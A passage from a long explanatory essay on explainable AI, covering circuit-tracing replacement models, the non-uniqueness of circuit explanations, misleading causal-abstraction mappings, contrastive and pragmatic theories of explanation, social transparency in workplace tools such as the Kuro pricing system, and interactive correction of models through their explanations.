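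The Sacramento experiment is better evidence than the graph because the graph describes the replacement model. That model is a surrogate for the network's insides, so its faithfulness is in question, as LIME's is. The company Goodfire reports in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* that its own best replacement reached 59% token accuracy (a token is a word or part of one), which it says is consistent with the original results. So even a good replacement often gets the next token wrong. For each prompt it explains, Anthropic's method adds corrections that make the replacement's output match the network's, but nobody has interpreted these corrections.

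The Anthropic researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They chose the prompts and judged whether the insight was satisfying, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of Claude's behaviour they can explain.

They also acknowledge a gap in the original graphs. Transcoders read and write only at a single word position, so a graph could show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence without showing why attention had fetched it. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how to trace some of these attention computations. This confirmed some earlier guesses and revealed new mechanisms, but left many questions about attention open. The OpenMOSS group has since built replacement models that cover attention too, and Neuronpedia, a website for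 interpretability tools, offers graphs of this kind for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Outside researchers have also scrutinised the work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers who search for a circuit assume there is one to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

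XOR is a useful test because algorithms with different intermediate steps can compute it. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first check passes. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check passes.

Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran each one with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting from algorithms, they chose two candidates and used interchange interventions to look for parts of the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

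Enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of this abundance comes from the task, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise added to them, and so offers few cases that could show an interpretation to be wrong. Also, a circuit that works alone may not be the one that determines the output when the whole network is running. And a network can contain the intermediate values of two algorithms in different places, so interventions on both may work because both sets of values are really there.

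Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, since a rival explanation shouldn't be dismissed for having one more unit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping between a given network and a given algorithm isn't unique either.

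Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible response, that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to correct a fault. But a regulator asking whether a bank considers applicants' religion can't accept two equally successful explanations of the bank's network if only one of them includes an estimate of the applicant's religion.

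### When the mapping does the computing

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations as the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can pass the interchange test on any network that solves the task, under a few further conditions. The most important are that the activations in every layer still determine the input exactly, and that some pattern of activations in each layer can produce each output.

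For example, suppose a layer in the network that adds three numbers contains 1, 2 and 3 in scrambled form but hasn't added any of them yet. An unrestricted mapping can unscramble them and compute *S* by adding the first two. When a researcher changes *S* to 9, the mapping can produce activations that make the network output 12, so the test succeeds even though the mapping did the addition.

The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists. To find out whether one could be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on the task with Juana and Kristi. The algorithm determined which of the two people was giving and then named the other. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, including untrained versions with random weights. An untrained model can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the mappings still reached 100% accuracy on test examples.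 The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping was almost perfect from the beginning of the model's training. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

This is a serious objection to relying on interchange accuracy alone, but it has a partial answer. The mapping succeeded on test examples that used the same names as the training examples. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names absent from the training examples, and its accuracy was low. This suggests that it had learned something specific to the training names rather than a general algorithm inside the model.

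Geiger and colleagues build on this answer. They accept that even a contrived mapping shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets a researcher control the output. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to find causal variables in language models and showed that these variables helped predict behaviour on altered tasks. For instance, if a model can judge whether a price lies between two numbers, one can ask whether it still succeeds when the price is in Turkish lira.

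Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, because later layers can easily use information stored in this form. This would rule out the contrived mappings in the theorem, but it might also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that store sequences non-linearly, though in 2025 they knew of no causal variable stored that way in a large pretrained language model.

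### Linear mappings can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the mapping is not enough, because even a linear mapping can join two parts of a network's activity that the network itself never connects. One part distinguishes between kinds of input, and the other steers the output. A swap then uses the first to drive the second, so the network appears to have a rule linking them.

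One demonstration used an absurd, invented rule of grammar in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "the woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are". No competent language model follows such a rule, but with a linear mapping, swapping the subject's gender in a Pythia model changed the number of the verb as the rule predicted.

Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so their second example is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a researcher might reasonably suppose that it stores whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing the "carry" value in 27 + 64 = 91 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 = 29 should change the answer to 81. They couldn't locate such a variable using rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping produced the predicted answers on held-out problems with high accuracy.

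Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions of activity that the mapping used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them. Removing random dimensions instead left accuracy at about 99.1%. They caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so the result is strong evidence rather than proof.

The carry example shows that testing on new inputs isn't always enough, because the mapping passed on new problems too. A further check is to look at where ordinary inputs lie before any swap. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lie in separate regions of activity, each of which produces the matching verb form. In the two misleading cases, the ordinary inputs all lay in a neutral region, and only the intervention moved them out of it.

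### Who can use an explanation of the inside?

A graph of the internal units of the bank's network would be of little use to the refused applicant. Geiger and colleagues say that a good explanation suits the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use it. So far, the people best placed to use such circuits are those who build and study models.

An auditor with access to the network could test it on the applicant's behalf. Suppose the bank has removed ethnicity from the inputs, but the network can estimate it from addresses and purchases. A high attribution for the address wouldn't show whether that estimate affects the decision, since an address can matter for other reasons. If the auditor could locate the estimate inside the network, she could swap it between two applicants, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changed. She could report the result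 in one plain sentence, and it wouldn't depend on a language model's description of its own reasoning. The applicant would still have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would have to rule out a misleading mapping of the kind Sutter and colleagues found.

Even a correct account of the network's insides explains only what causes the model's output. Suppose the auditor finds that the network uses income to predict how much the applicant will save, and that raising this internal prediction turns the refusal into an approval. This shows what the network learned from past customers, but it doesn't show that the applicant would save more if she earned more, because those customers' records fit more than one causal graph.

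In the simpler case of the fever model, a doctor who looked inside would see the subtraction, which is a better clue than the wall sensor's attribution. But to understand why the model subtracts, she would have to know that the skin sensor also picks up the warmth of the room, and the model doesn't contain that fact.

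## Why should an explanation depend on who asks and for what purpose?

The refused applicant, a regulator and an engineer can all ask why the bank turned down the loan and need different answers. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a theory of why this happens in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and pointed out that people can use the same words to ask different questions.

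### One refusal, several questions

Van Fraassen identified a why-question by three things:

$$Q=\langle P,\;X,\;R\rangle$$

The topic *P* is the statement the person wants explained. The contrast class *X* contains the topic and the alternatives she has in mind. The relevance relation *R* determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose. An answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". It is true only if *P* and *A* are true, the alternatives are false, and *A* stands in the relation *R* to the topic and its alternatives.

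The applicant scored 200,000 and needed 225,000. Suppose her neighbour, who also has savings of 25,000 but earns 100,000, got a loan. Suppose also that the bank lent to the applicant last year, when her figures were the same but the threshold was 200,000. Her question "Why was I refused?" could then mean several things.

| Her comparison | The alternative in the contrast class | Answer |
|---|---|---|
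| An approval | "The bank approved me" | Her score was 25,000 points too low |
| Her neighbour | "The bank refused my neighbour" | She earns 25,000 dollars less |
| Last year's decision | "The bank refused me last year" | The bank raised its threshold |

All these answers are true of the same refusal. If she wants to know why she was refused rather than approved, the bank could also mention her savings, since another 5,000 dollars would have been enough. But savings can't explain why her neighbour did better, because they have the same amount. A feature attribution for her score wouldn't include the threshold, which is what has changed since last year.

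*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an explanation in such cases must cite a difference between what happened and the alternative. Suppose a user expects a program to identify a bird in a photograph as a magpie, but it names another species. Pointing to the bird's beak and feathers would not explain why, because magpies have those too. Mentioning the white colouring that a magpie has and this bird lacks would help.

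The relevance relation matters even when the comparison is clear. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her may want to know which figure to change, or why the bank cares about savings at all. Jin and colleagues give a similar example about a program that predicts house prices. A seller may want an explanation that helps her raise her house's value, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from his own estimate.

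Sometimes the right response is to reject the question. If the bank refused the neighbour too, it didn't treat the two women differently, so there is no difference to explain. Someone at the bank should tell the applicant this, but a program that produces the same chart for every refusal would leave her believing that the neighbour had been treated differently.

### What people expect from an explanation

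Van Fraassen's theory describes the structure of a question but doesn't predict which answer people will find satisfying. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 social science publications for evidence on this. He complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. His four conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence.

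Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Much of the support for this claim comes from philosophers' analysis of why-questions, but psychologists have also run experiments. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites several in which people were more likely to ask for contrastive explanations when an event seemed abnormal. It also cites a software study in which Lim and Dey found that users asked for them more often when an application's behaviour seemed inappropriate.

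People who ask why something happened often don't say what they are comparing it with. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This is a good answer for someone who wonders why Elmo drank anything, but a bad one for someone who wonders why he didn't have tea. A system that guesses the wrong comparison can give a correct explanation that doesn't answer the user's question. A correct guess makes explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) repeats Lipton's point that the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases, and doesn't need to know every cause of either.

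Miller also concludes that explanations are selective. People pick one or two causes from a very large number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. In a 1982 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a man who died in a car accident on his way home. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left work unusually early. When people imagined how he might have survived, they changed his route more often in the first version and his departure time more often in the second. The route and the departure time were equally necessary for the accident, so their changes reflected what people notice rather than what mattered most.

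Miller also concludes that "probabilities probably don't matter", by which he means that citing a statistic works less well than citing a cause. He accepts that truth and likelihood are important, but argues that a statistical pattern is unsatisfying until someone explains the pattern itself. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refuses 80% of people with her savings. She now knows that her case is typical, but not why the bank refuses such people. Much of the case for Miller's conclusion is an argument about what counts as an answer to a why-question, and it doesn't show that people can do without probabilities. A doctor deciding whether to follow a program's advice still needs to know how often the program is wrong.

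Finally, Miller says that explanations are social. People offer them in conversation and fit them to what they think the other person already believes. This idea rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to say what is relevant and no more than is needed. In 1993, the psychologist Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to explain a young man's crime to a listener. Participants said more about his circumstances if the listener already knew about his personality, and vice versa.

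Almost all of this evidence is about people explaining things to other people. To extend it to machines, Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kinds of explanation from them. This prediction is plausible but needs its own tests. People's expectations are also an imperfect guide to what will help them. If they prefer explanations that cite unusual causes, a designer who follows that preference may leave out an ordinary cause that the user could have changed.

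### Explanation as help with inference

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define a model or prediction as explainable to an audience, in a given conversation, to the extent that the explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences they need for the purposes at issue. They say the question of whether a system is explainable has no answer until someone specifies an audience and a purpose.

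The definition depends on their view that understanding something means being able to make the relevant inferences about it. Someone who has memorised facts about hard disks but can't work out why a computer has stopped doesn't understand computers. Which inferences matter depends on the situation. A man may say he understands his fridge because he can keep food fresh in it, and then say he doesn't understand it when it breaks. He hasn't forgotten anything, but now he needs to work out how to repair it.

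Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. Song and colleagues built the model for a military hospital in Beijing, and its predictions could influence whether doctors withdraw life support. It correctly predicted the outcome for 88% of patients in a validation set that included some from another hospital. Song and colleagues called the model interpretable because it was a linear formula with nine inputs, representing clinical facts and familiar features of brain activity. Earlier studies had linked some of those features to consciousness.

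Nyrup and Robinson agree that this makes the model highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with other research. They treat a hospital's decision to use the model and a doctor's reasoning about a patient as separate purposes with their own requirements. A hospital would need to judge, for instance, whether its patients resemble those in the study, and it can't do that from the nine coefficients.

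Sendak and colleagues built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

Even a very simple rule may not help someone understand a model. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a model that predicts traffic jams at a junction whenever a group of pixels in the city's camera images is active. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, an engineer can't connect the rule to anything she knows about traffic. If they show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, she can work out that roadworks might make the model unreliable. If they show a car park across the city, she knows which place the model relies on but not why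 it predicts jams at the junction. To understand that, she needs knowledge of traffic that further details about the model won't provide.

Nyrup has since revised the framework with new co-authors. According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, the 2026 version draws on research into AI literacy, or what people need to know to use AI sensibly.

Fitting explanations to their audience could reward flattery. A letter telling the applicant that she only just missed out might please her more than one that told her what to change. Nyrup and Robinson's definition gives some protection, because the letter fails if she needs to improve her chances and can't tell from it how to do so. They also start from what the audience should be able to do, whereas some earlier accounts started from what the audience wants to know. But someone still has to choose the purposes. A bank might prefer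 fewer complaints to better-informed customers, and an explainer with an interest in the outcome has little reason to admit it made that choice. Nyrup and Robinson regard disagreement about purposes as ethical, and their framework is meant to bring it into the open but can't resolve it.

### Must a good explanation be true?

A pragmatist can hold that the quality of an explanation depends on context without accepting that any story will do for a suitable audience, because context selects among true statements and does not make them true. Van Fraassen's theory supports this position, since an answer is true only if the reason it gives, *A*, is true. The bank can tell the applicant about her income or about its new threshold, depending on what she asks, but it can't say that she missed a payment if she didn't.

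The reply doesn't answer the best-known objection, which the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon published in 1987. Van Fraassen's formal theory puts no restriction on the relevance relation, so "astrological influence" could serve as one. A statement about the position of Mars would then qualify as an explanation of someone's illness. Requiring the statement to be true wouldn't exclude it, because Mars really was in that position.

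A pragmatist therefore needs a standard of relevance as well as truth. Van Fraassen thought that scientific explanations must draw on science for both their information and the criteria for judging them. The bank can test whether a fact is relevant by changing it in the program and seeing whether the decision changes. The applicant may have applied on a Tuesday, but changing the day wouldn't change the decision, so the day can't explain it. Her purpose determines which question the bank should answer, but whether an answer is correct depends on what actually affects the decision.

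Nyrup and Robinson are more permissive. In their version of the objection, an AI system predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an astrological account would be a good explanation if the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. They compare "good explanation" with "big", which also depends on context, since 18 centimetres is big for an insect but small for a person.

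Nyrup and Robinson expect such cases to be rare because relatives nearly always want a story that is also true. Critics can also object to the purpose, since giving relatives nothing more than a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this criticism is stronger than a dispute over the word "explanation", and they want to allow that a dying patient's need for a meaningful story might sometimes outweigh accuracy. Whatever its merits, that view doesn't apply to a refused loan. Applicants need to decide what to do next and whether to complain, and a false explanation can mislead them about both.

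The philosopher Andrés Páez relaxes the requirement of truth for a different reason. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that the field should aim at understanding rather than explanation. Philosophers usually require an explanation to be true. Strictly applied, that requirement would rule out a surrogate model, which only approximates the original. But people can gain understanding from a model with false assumptions. Students, for example, understand gases better after learning a model in which molecules have no size and don't attract each other. Páez concludes that simplified models are the best way to understand a complex model as a whole, and that people also need them to understand its individual decisions.

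In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) also treat understanding as the goal of explanation, and say that it comes in degrees. Someone who knows that flipping a switch turns on a bulb can use the light, while someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit can also work out how other electrical devices behave. Which kind of understanding is better depends on what the person has to do.

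Páez's comparison with science has a weak point, because a physicist knows that the simple gas model fails at high pressure, but the recipient of a surrogate model seldom knows where it fails. For example, a straight line fitted over too wide a range of savings can mislead an applicant about saving even though she feels she understands the model perfectly. So a developer who adopts Páez's goal has to check whether recipients can predict what the model will do, and tell them where the approximation stops working.

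### From the recipient to the organisation

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl argued in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) that every explainable system raises the question "explainable to whom?" The usual answer is a single user at a screen. Ehsan and other researchers then pointed out that many people use AI systems at work, where their colleagues have information that the model lacks.

In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed "social transparency", which means showing users how other people have dealt with a system's earlier outputs. In workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, they settled on four things to show users: who received a recommendation, what they did and how it turned out, why they did it, and when.

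They then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or developed AI systems, eight of them salespeople. Each interviewee played a salesperson pricing software for an invented client. They saw an AI system's recommended price of $100 and the features it was based on, then set their own price and rated their confidence. Next they saw a summary of how colleagues had fared with earlier recommendations, followed by three colleagues' records, and again gave a price and a confidence rating.

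| 29 interviewees | Before seeing colleagues' records | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six of them lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Several said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more. Of the four kinds of information, they ranked what colleagues had done and why well above who those colleagues were and when they did it.

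Ehsan and colleagues say they didn't design the study to measure the effect of social transparency. It had no comparison group, and the researchers had written the records. One record showed a director selling below cost to keep a customer, so the fall in prices isn't surprising. Because the client was invented, nobody can say whether the lower prices were better. Some interviewees took the director's discount as permission to do the same, which suggests that colleagues' records can lead people to defer to a boss instead of a machine. One of these interviewees also warned that some employers could use the records to watch their staff.

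Colleagues' records show how the model has performed, though a critic might object that they don't explain it. Much of their value comes from answering a different question. A salesperson who asks "Why $100?" may want to know why the program produced that number or why she should charge it. The second question is about her decision rather than the program, and the answer may involve factors the model doesn't include, such as a client's internal budget or a pandemic.

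### The Kuro case

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case of the sociotechnical gap, computer scientist Mark Ackerman's term for the distance between what people need from a technology in their social setting and what it can support. A large technology company spent $5 million on a pricing system that the paper calls Kuro. The system was 90% accurate and showed sellers the three most important features behind each price, along with a confidence score. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful.

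One of the researchers spent a year working with the company to find out why. Junior sellers saw Kuro as "godlike" and didn't feel able to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Senior sellers thought they knew better than Kuro. Sellers didn't know what to do with the confidence score, and one asked, "Confidence with respect to what?" Teams of about five served each client, but the designers had imagined one person working with one AI. Overriding a price led to audits and escalations, so ignoring Kuro was easier than disagreeing with it.

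The team asked sellers to record borderline recommendations in a shared spreadsheet, along with what they had done and a brief reason. Within a week the spreadsheet had more than 400 entries, and engagement rose from 10% to 42%. After the company built colleagues' actions and reasons into Kuro, engagement reached 87%.

This is good evidence that accuracy and a list of features weren't enough to get people to use the system. It is weaker evidence that social transparency caused the whole increase in engagement, because there was no comparison group and the company had also been consulting its sellers about what was wrong. Higher engagement also doesn't show that sellers set better prices, since it would have risen just as much if they had copied one another's mistakes. Only controlled tests could show whether social transparency improves decisions.

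The difficulty extends beyond sales to medicine. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) warns that a system that advises clinicians and explains its advice may narrow the gap no more than a system without explanations, or than the basic reasoning clinicians already use. Afroogh and colleagues would give up post-hoc explanation but keep the concern with context, which they call "user-sensible AI".

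### The cost of context, and how to test it

Fitting explanations to people takes work. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose that designers ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. All the answers can change with each new audience. At the company that used Kuro, staff resisted new questionnaires and wanted to use existing paperwork first. A developer said that a 36-item checklist about explanations was "too much trouble for too little value". Ehsan and colleagues also describe a prototype that analysed mental-health patients' Facebook posts, with their consent. Some clinicians had so many patients that they doubted they could review the results before appointments, even if the tool explained them well.

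Context also makes explanations harder to evaluate, because no single score works for all purposes. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) discusses a compromise by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who distinguish three levels of testing. The most realistic and expensive tests involve real users doing their own work. Cheaper tests give people a simplified task, and the cheapest use a formal measure with no people involved. Developers can use the cheaper tests to discard bad methods early, but a good result on them is only useful if it predicts what happens in real use.

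*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) proposes another way to save effort, by testing whether an explanation is technically correct separately from whether people can use it. Someone who invents a faster way to compute counterfactual explanations would then need to check only that they are correct and have the desired technical properties, because counterfactual explanations are already an established type. Only a new type of explanation, or a new way of presenting one, would need tests with users.

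The separation is useful because a fluent letter can't make up for a wrong calculation. But if explanations depend on context, "established" has to mean established for a particular audience and purpose. An experiment showing that loan applicants understand counterfactual explanations is little evidence of whether doctors do. Correct statements can also lead people to wrong conclusions, as happened with Beckers's customer, who spent the savings her loan depended on. The bank could check its calculations once for all its applicants, but it would need to test the letter on people like its recipients and ask them what they would do next.

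## How does an interactive explanation work, and can language models provide one?

Even a well-tested letter can't answer every applicant's follow-up questions. Suppose the refused applicant reads that savings of 30,000 would have been enough, but she supports her parents and can't save any faster. She would like to ask what else would work, and whether a better-paid job alone would be enough.

Designers call an explanation "interactive" in three senses. The recipient may be able to choose what she sees, such as a chart for a different feature, ask follow-up questions and get answers computed for her case, or correct the model by marking one of its reasons as wrong. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* separates inspecting an explanation from correcting it. Only correction changes the model, so it matters who can make corrections. A biologist training her own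 classifier should be able to correct it, but a bank can't let applicants change the formula it uses to assess them.

### Asking for a different counterfactual

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) criticize many interactive tools for letting users switch charts or methods but not adjust the content of an explanation to fit their questions. They built Glass-Box to demonstrate explanations that users can adjust. It explains the decisions of a loan model trained on German credit records, and people can talk or type to it.

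Glass-Box gives counterfactual explanations, which the recipient steers with a few kinds of question. Applied to the bank's formula, they would work like this:

| Her question | What the system looks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | The counterfactual that changes the fewest features | Savings of 30,000 |
| "Why, despite my savings?" | One that leaves savings alone | An income of 100,000 |
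| "Why, given my income and savings?" | One that changes both | For example, an income of 80,000 and savings of 29,000 |
| "What if I earned 85,000?" | The model's output for the new figures | A score of 210,000, so still a refusal |

If she keeps asking "Why?", Glass-Box works through the remaining counterfactuals, shortest first, until it has none left.

The loan model behind Glass-Box is a decision tree, which makes it easy to search for explanations. A series of tests leads each applicant to an end point, called a leaf, which gives the decision. Glass-Box looks for leaves with the opposite decision that the applicant could reach by changing the fewest features. Her question narrows the search, since "despite" rules out some features and "given" requires others. The explanations come from the tree itself, so they are faithful to it.

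These explanations are not causal, as Sokol and Flach point out. The last row of the table ignores the extra savings that a real raise to 85,000 would bring, so the applicant might turn down a job that would have got her the loan. A designer can add a causal model, but dialogue alone doesn't provide one.

People can also ask Glass-Box whether a decision is fair. It looks for a counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic, such as gender, and reports unfair treatment if it finds one. This is the but-for test again, so it would miss the discrimination in Beckers's example of the two recruiters.

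Sokol and Flach showed Glass-Box to six AI experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival, and collected informal comments. Many were satisfied with the answers and said that the personalised ones, unlike the default, gave them what they were looking for. People also tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, where it might not hold. The most common worry was that nobody could argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. The worry is justified, since an applicant can use Glass-Box to explore a decision but not to contest it. Informal comments from 17 volunteers can't show that the dialogue improves understanding.

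Allowing unlimited questions would also let someone reconstruct the bank's whole model, because an answer such as "had you been older than 25" reveals the exact age at which the tree splits. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions, or replacing exact figures with phrases such as "slightly older". Removing exact figures would make the advice much less useful to someone who needs to know how much to save.

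### Correcting a model through its explanation

EluciDebug, an early system for correcting models, sorted emails into categories and showed users which words had influenced each decision and by how much. Users could raise or lower a word's weight. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, report that EluciDebug helped people understand the classifier and adapt it to their needs more quickly. Editing weights works when each one belongs to a recognisable word, but users need another way to correct a deep network's mistakes.

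Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed one in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). Their approach, explanatory interactive learning, builds on active learning, in which a program picks the examples that would be most useful for a person to label. Teso and Kersting added explanations to the loop:

1. The program trains a model on the labelled examples it has.
2. It picks an unlabelled example, predicts its label and explains the prediction, for instance with LIME.
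3. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, she corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation relies on something irrelevant, she marks the irrelevant part.
4. The program turns her correction into training material and trains the model again.
5. The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the person's time runs out.

An interactive explanation can also reveal when a prediction is right for the wrong reason. In ordinary active learning, the person would confirm the label and the model would keep relying on that reason. For example, the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" could label a post correctly, and only the explanation would show that it had used that word.

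There are two ways to carry out step 4. The original method, CAIPI, makes extra training examples by copying the post, replacing "Posting" with something else and keeping the label. After enough copies, the word no longer helps to predict the label, so the model is less likely to use it. This works with any kind of model.

The other way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise. In simplified form, the total is

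$$L=-\sum_{n}\log p_n+\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

Here *pₙ* is the probability the model gives the correct label of example *n*, and *pₙₖ* is the probability it gives label *k*. *Aₙd* is 1 if the person marked feature *d* of that example as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes sensitivity of the model's output to marked features. This second term requires gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for random forests.

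*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) tested both on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Their version had decoy pixels that revealed the label in the training pictures but not in the test pictures.

| Correction | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| One altered copy of each picture | 93% | 82% |
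| Three altered copies | 92% | 85% |
| Five altered copies | 92% | 85% |
| Penalty | 89% | 85% |

The correction largely removed the effect of the false cue, and one copy per picture produced most of the improvement. But a program, rather than a person, played the user and marked every decoy pixel correctly, as is common in this research. The experiment tested only perfect corrections, so it doesn't show how well a tired annotator would do.

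The second test used real data on sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. A network given images taken at many wavelengths of light distinguished healthy leaves from diseased ones with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good. Heatmaps showed that it was using the agar, the gel on which the leaf samples lay. With a penalty for using the background, its accuracy on the original images fell to 95%.

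Schramowski and colleagues tested whether the corrected network had stopped relying on the background by replacing the background with a uniform value. With one choice of value, the uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%. With another, the scores were 81% and 87%. This test provides much better evidence than a new heatmap that avoids the agar, because the penalty acts on the same gradients that the heatmap displays. A network could learn to keep those gradients small and still use the background in some other way. The correction was less successful with ordinary colour photographs, where the team couldn't completely stop the network from using the background.

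A corrected model may even look worse on a standard test. One network, trained on everyday photographs, had learned to recognise horses from a source tag in the corner of the picture. After correction, it no longer relied on the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test pictures probably carry the same tag, in which case some of the uncorrected network's right answers depended on it.

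### When the person's correction is wrong

The loop assumes that the person can recognise a bad reason, but the fever model shows how this can fail. The model subtracts the wall sensor's reading to correct the skin sensor's reading for the warmth of the room. A doctor who sees that the wall sensor counted for −3 might reasonably object that room temperature has nothing to do with fever, and mark it as irrelevant. The program would then train the model to ignore the wall sensor, and its estimates would get worse. This can happen even when the explanation is faithful and the doctor knows her medicine, because a reading that has nothing to do with fever can still help the model estimate it.

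Another problem arises at the start of training, when the model has learned little and its explanations can be arbitrarily bad. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* acknowledges that these explanations may confuse the user by drawing her attention to the wrong things.

Another limitation of CAIPI is that the person can mark a feature as irrelevant but can't specify that it should count for less or more. With the method in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023), she can supply the correct attribution instead. The program then creates a new example by replacing the feature with a reference value, and sets the target to the correct output minus the attribution.

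Suppose someone is training a model to imitate the bank's formula, and the model gives savings too little weight. For the refused applicant, the correct attribution for savings, compared with a reference of 30,000, is −25,000. The new example therefore has an income of 75,000, savings of 30,000 and a score of 200,000 − (−25,000) = 225,000, which matches the formula. If the trainer could only mark savings as irrelevant, the program would create an example with the same income and savings but a score of 200,000, and the model would learn that savings don't matter.

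In their tests, this approach needed fewer examples than CAIPI to perform as well, but again most of the experts were simulated. A person would have to know that savings account for −25,000 rather than −15,000, and people who know that much about a problem can often write down the formula themselves.

Teso and colleagues describe many other forms of correction. Some systems show which training examples led to a prediction, so the user can fix a wrong label. Others summarise the model as rules, and the user can change "age over 26" to "age over 30". A comparison they cite found that no method for correcting feature attributions was best on every measure. They also list design principles from the EluciDebug project, including that users should be able to undo a change and see what effect their feedback had, which matters because people stop giving feedback when they see no effect.

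### From a question to a computed answer

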